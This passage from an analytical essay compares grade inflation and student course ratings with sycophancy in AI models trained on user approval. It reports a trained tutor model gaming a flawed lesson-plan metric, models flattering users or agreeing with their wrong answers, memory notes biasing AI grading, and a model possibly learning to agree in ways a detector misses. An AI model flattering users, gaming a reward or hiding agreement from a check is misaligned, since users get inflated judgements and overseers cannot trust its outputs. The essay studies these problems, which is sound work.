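The design could have separated these explanations. Llama-8B, the smallest model, gave too many points to about 45 percent of the answers to hard questions that the researchers checked. Because students were randomly assigned to graders, the researchers could have tested whether undeserved points make students happier by comparing satisfaction with Llama-8B's grading and with stricter grading of similar work, without adjusting for the mark. Their published comparison adjusts for the mark, which removes the effect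 that a lenient grader would have. After the adjustment, students had little overall preference among the graders.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied both learning and ratings in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises, for applied science, mathematics and business-related courses. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools immediately and which would wait a term. About 7,200 students took part between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

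Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the classes that waited (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59). Ratings on the universities' ordinary course evaluations fell by 0.11 standard deviations (margin of error −0.31 to 0.10), so the true change could be zero.

Instructors who worked to help their students learn more did not get detectably higher ratings. A strong link between learning and ratings looks unlikely in these courses, but a weak one remains possible. If a student's rating and learning had a correlation of .30, a gain of 0.32 in learning would raise ratings by only about 0.10, which is just within the margin of error.

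In a separate survey, 16 times as many students said the AI aids had improved their experience as said the aids had made it worse. Fewer than half of the students in the classes with AI answered, though, and those with a good experience may have been more likely to reply. A company relying on this survey would have judged its tutor a success, but the course evaluations showed no improvement, and only the exams showed how much more the students had learned.

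Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, found that nine of ten recent papers testing AI tutors with real students used satisfaction or students' own reports of what they had learned. They built six measures of how students use a tutor, including whether students explore ideas or just ask for answers, and whether they resist hints. They applied the measures to 100 conversations from a writing course in which students had also rated ChatGPT's responses. No measure had a correlation with satisfaction stronger than .12 in either direction.

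With only 100 conversations, a true correlation of up to about .2 could easily look like zero. The measures also describe what students do with a tutor, and Kobler and colleagues did not check them against exam results. They call the pattern a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion" and link it to research showing that students mistake smooth explanations for learning, as students did in the Harvard physics experiment. But an inversion would mean that worse tutors got better ratings, and the researchers found almost no relationship.

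### When the raters were right

Developers who distrust ratings can instead train a tutor on a direct measure of good teaching. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tried this in *The learner who does not learn* and found that people's ratings were the better guide.

The researchers wrote a metric for lesson plans. For each case, an AI tutor read about a learner and planned five activities, making five choices for each one, such as how difficult the material should be and how much support to give. The metric scored each of the 25 choices against the learner's situation, from −1 to 1, and averaged the scores. They picked the 30 lowest-scoring plans out of 2,000, trained a model to do better on the metric, and asked 31 trained educators to rate the plans from before and after training without knowing what had changed.

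The average score on the metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42. The educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 on a 5-point scale, while their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

The metric was flawed because it scored each choice separately, so the highest-scoring plan was to find the best option and use it in all five activities. The trained model did this every time. A learner who needed a lot of help in the first activity would get just as much in the fifth, even if they had improved. Several educators complained about the repetition, which the metric could not detect.

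Part of the drop in ratings may also have come from the trained model's descriptions of its activities, which the educators could see. These had become stock phrases that no longer mentioned the learner. The educators were not good at spotting smaller differences. Before the training, 90 percent of their ratings were a 4 or a 5, and they rated the plans with the lowest metric scores as highly as those with the best. They did notice a gross failure, which is also what students' ratings are best at detecting.

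These educators were not the learners, so a plan that flattered a learner would not have flattered them. The study is better evidence about outside raters than about user ratings. It also illustrates the problem of coaching that arises when instructors are judged by exam scores.

### Faster than an instructor can change

An instructor sees one set of average ratings per class each term and decides how to respond, if at all. Many would be ashamed to give an A to careless work, even if it raised their ratings. Morrill's model represents this as conscientiousness.

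Training on a very large number of responses makes a language model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even though the model has no career to protect and need not intend to please anyone. The nearest parallel is Stroebe's instructor who lowers standards without meaning to. Other reward signals and the penalty for moving away from the original model restrain this tendency. The developer sets both and can weaken them by accident, as the GPT-4o update shows.

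Speed also makes mistakes easier to undo. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours, while Harvard's faculty voted to limit A's only after two decades of rising grades.

### Praise for one person at a time

A strict or lenient grading standard usually applies to a whole class, and students can compare their marks. An AI assistant can respond differently to each user, in conversations nobody else sees. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) simulated students who put questions to five OpenAI models. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to the same amount when the student mentioned the right one. This effect, which an instructor marking from an answer key would avoid, was stronger in smaller models.

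Memory of earlier conversations could also bias an assistant's grading. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), AI models wrote notes for themselves in one session and used them in later ones, where they graded mathematical proofs. Notes calling for empathy led two of Anthropic's Opus models to give higher grades to flawed proofs. Notes calling for rigor led all five models tested to give lower grades to strong proofs. A user who once needed kindness could therefore get inflated marks on unrelated work.

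OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Goedecke suspects in *Advanced AI sycophancy* that newer models are learning subtler ways to flatter "smart, neurotic information workers" who would see through obvious praise. This is only one user's impression, and it would be hard to check by giving every model the same prompts, because the flattery would depend on the person.

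### Praise without a transcript

A student may need an A for medical school that only the instructor can give. Praise from an AI assistant doesn't appear on a transcript, and a user who dislikes a blunt answer can ask a different assistant. Users therefore have less to gain from leniency than students do, which ought to weaken the exchange of leniency for good ratings.

On the other hand, employers may eventually discount generous grades, but users rarely learn that an assistant has called thousands of other business plans excellent. Developers also benefit when people come back, much as instructors in Morrill's model benefit from enrollment. Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives companies little reason to reduce sycophancy, although OpenAI withdrew its update within days once the behavior became obvious.

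### Tests with known answers

Developers can test models much more easily than universities can test instructors. They can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, have the user state a false belief, and count how often the model agrees. A university can't have an instructor grade the same essay a thousand times with a different student's opinion attached each time. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks.

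Knowing the correct answers also makes it possible to correct the ratings more precisely. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with 60 percent of raters, a penalty of about 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' preference, and the model would keep agreeing 30 percent of the time, however strong the training. This is the same idea as subtracting the effect of expected grades from student ratings. But the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, while a university that adjusts for grades usually can't tell which A's the students deserved.

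The correction needs a program that can recognize agreement, which is difficult because a model can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention, without saying that the user is right. If training penalizes only the agreement that the program detects, the model may learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar penalty from the scores made the selected responses less sycophantic.

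None of this helps much when there is no right answer to check, as with advice about a marriage or a career. For such cases, Cheng and colleagues used the judgments of strangers who had no stake in either side. Universities could do something similar with grading. If instructors regraded a random sample of papers from one another's sections without seeing the original marks, a department could find out who grades leniently without looking at student ratings.
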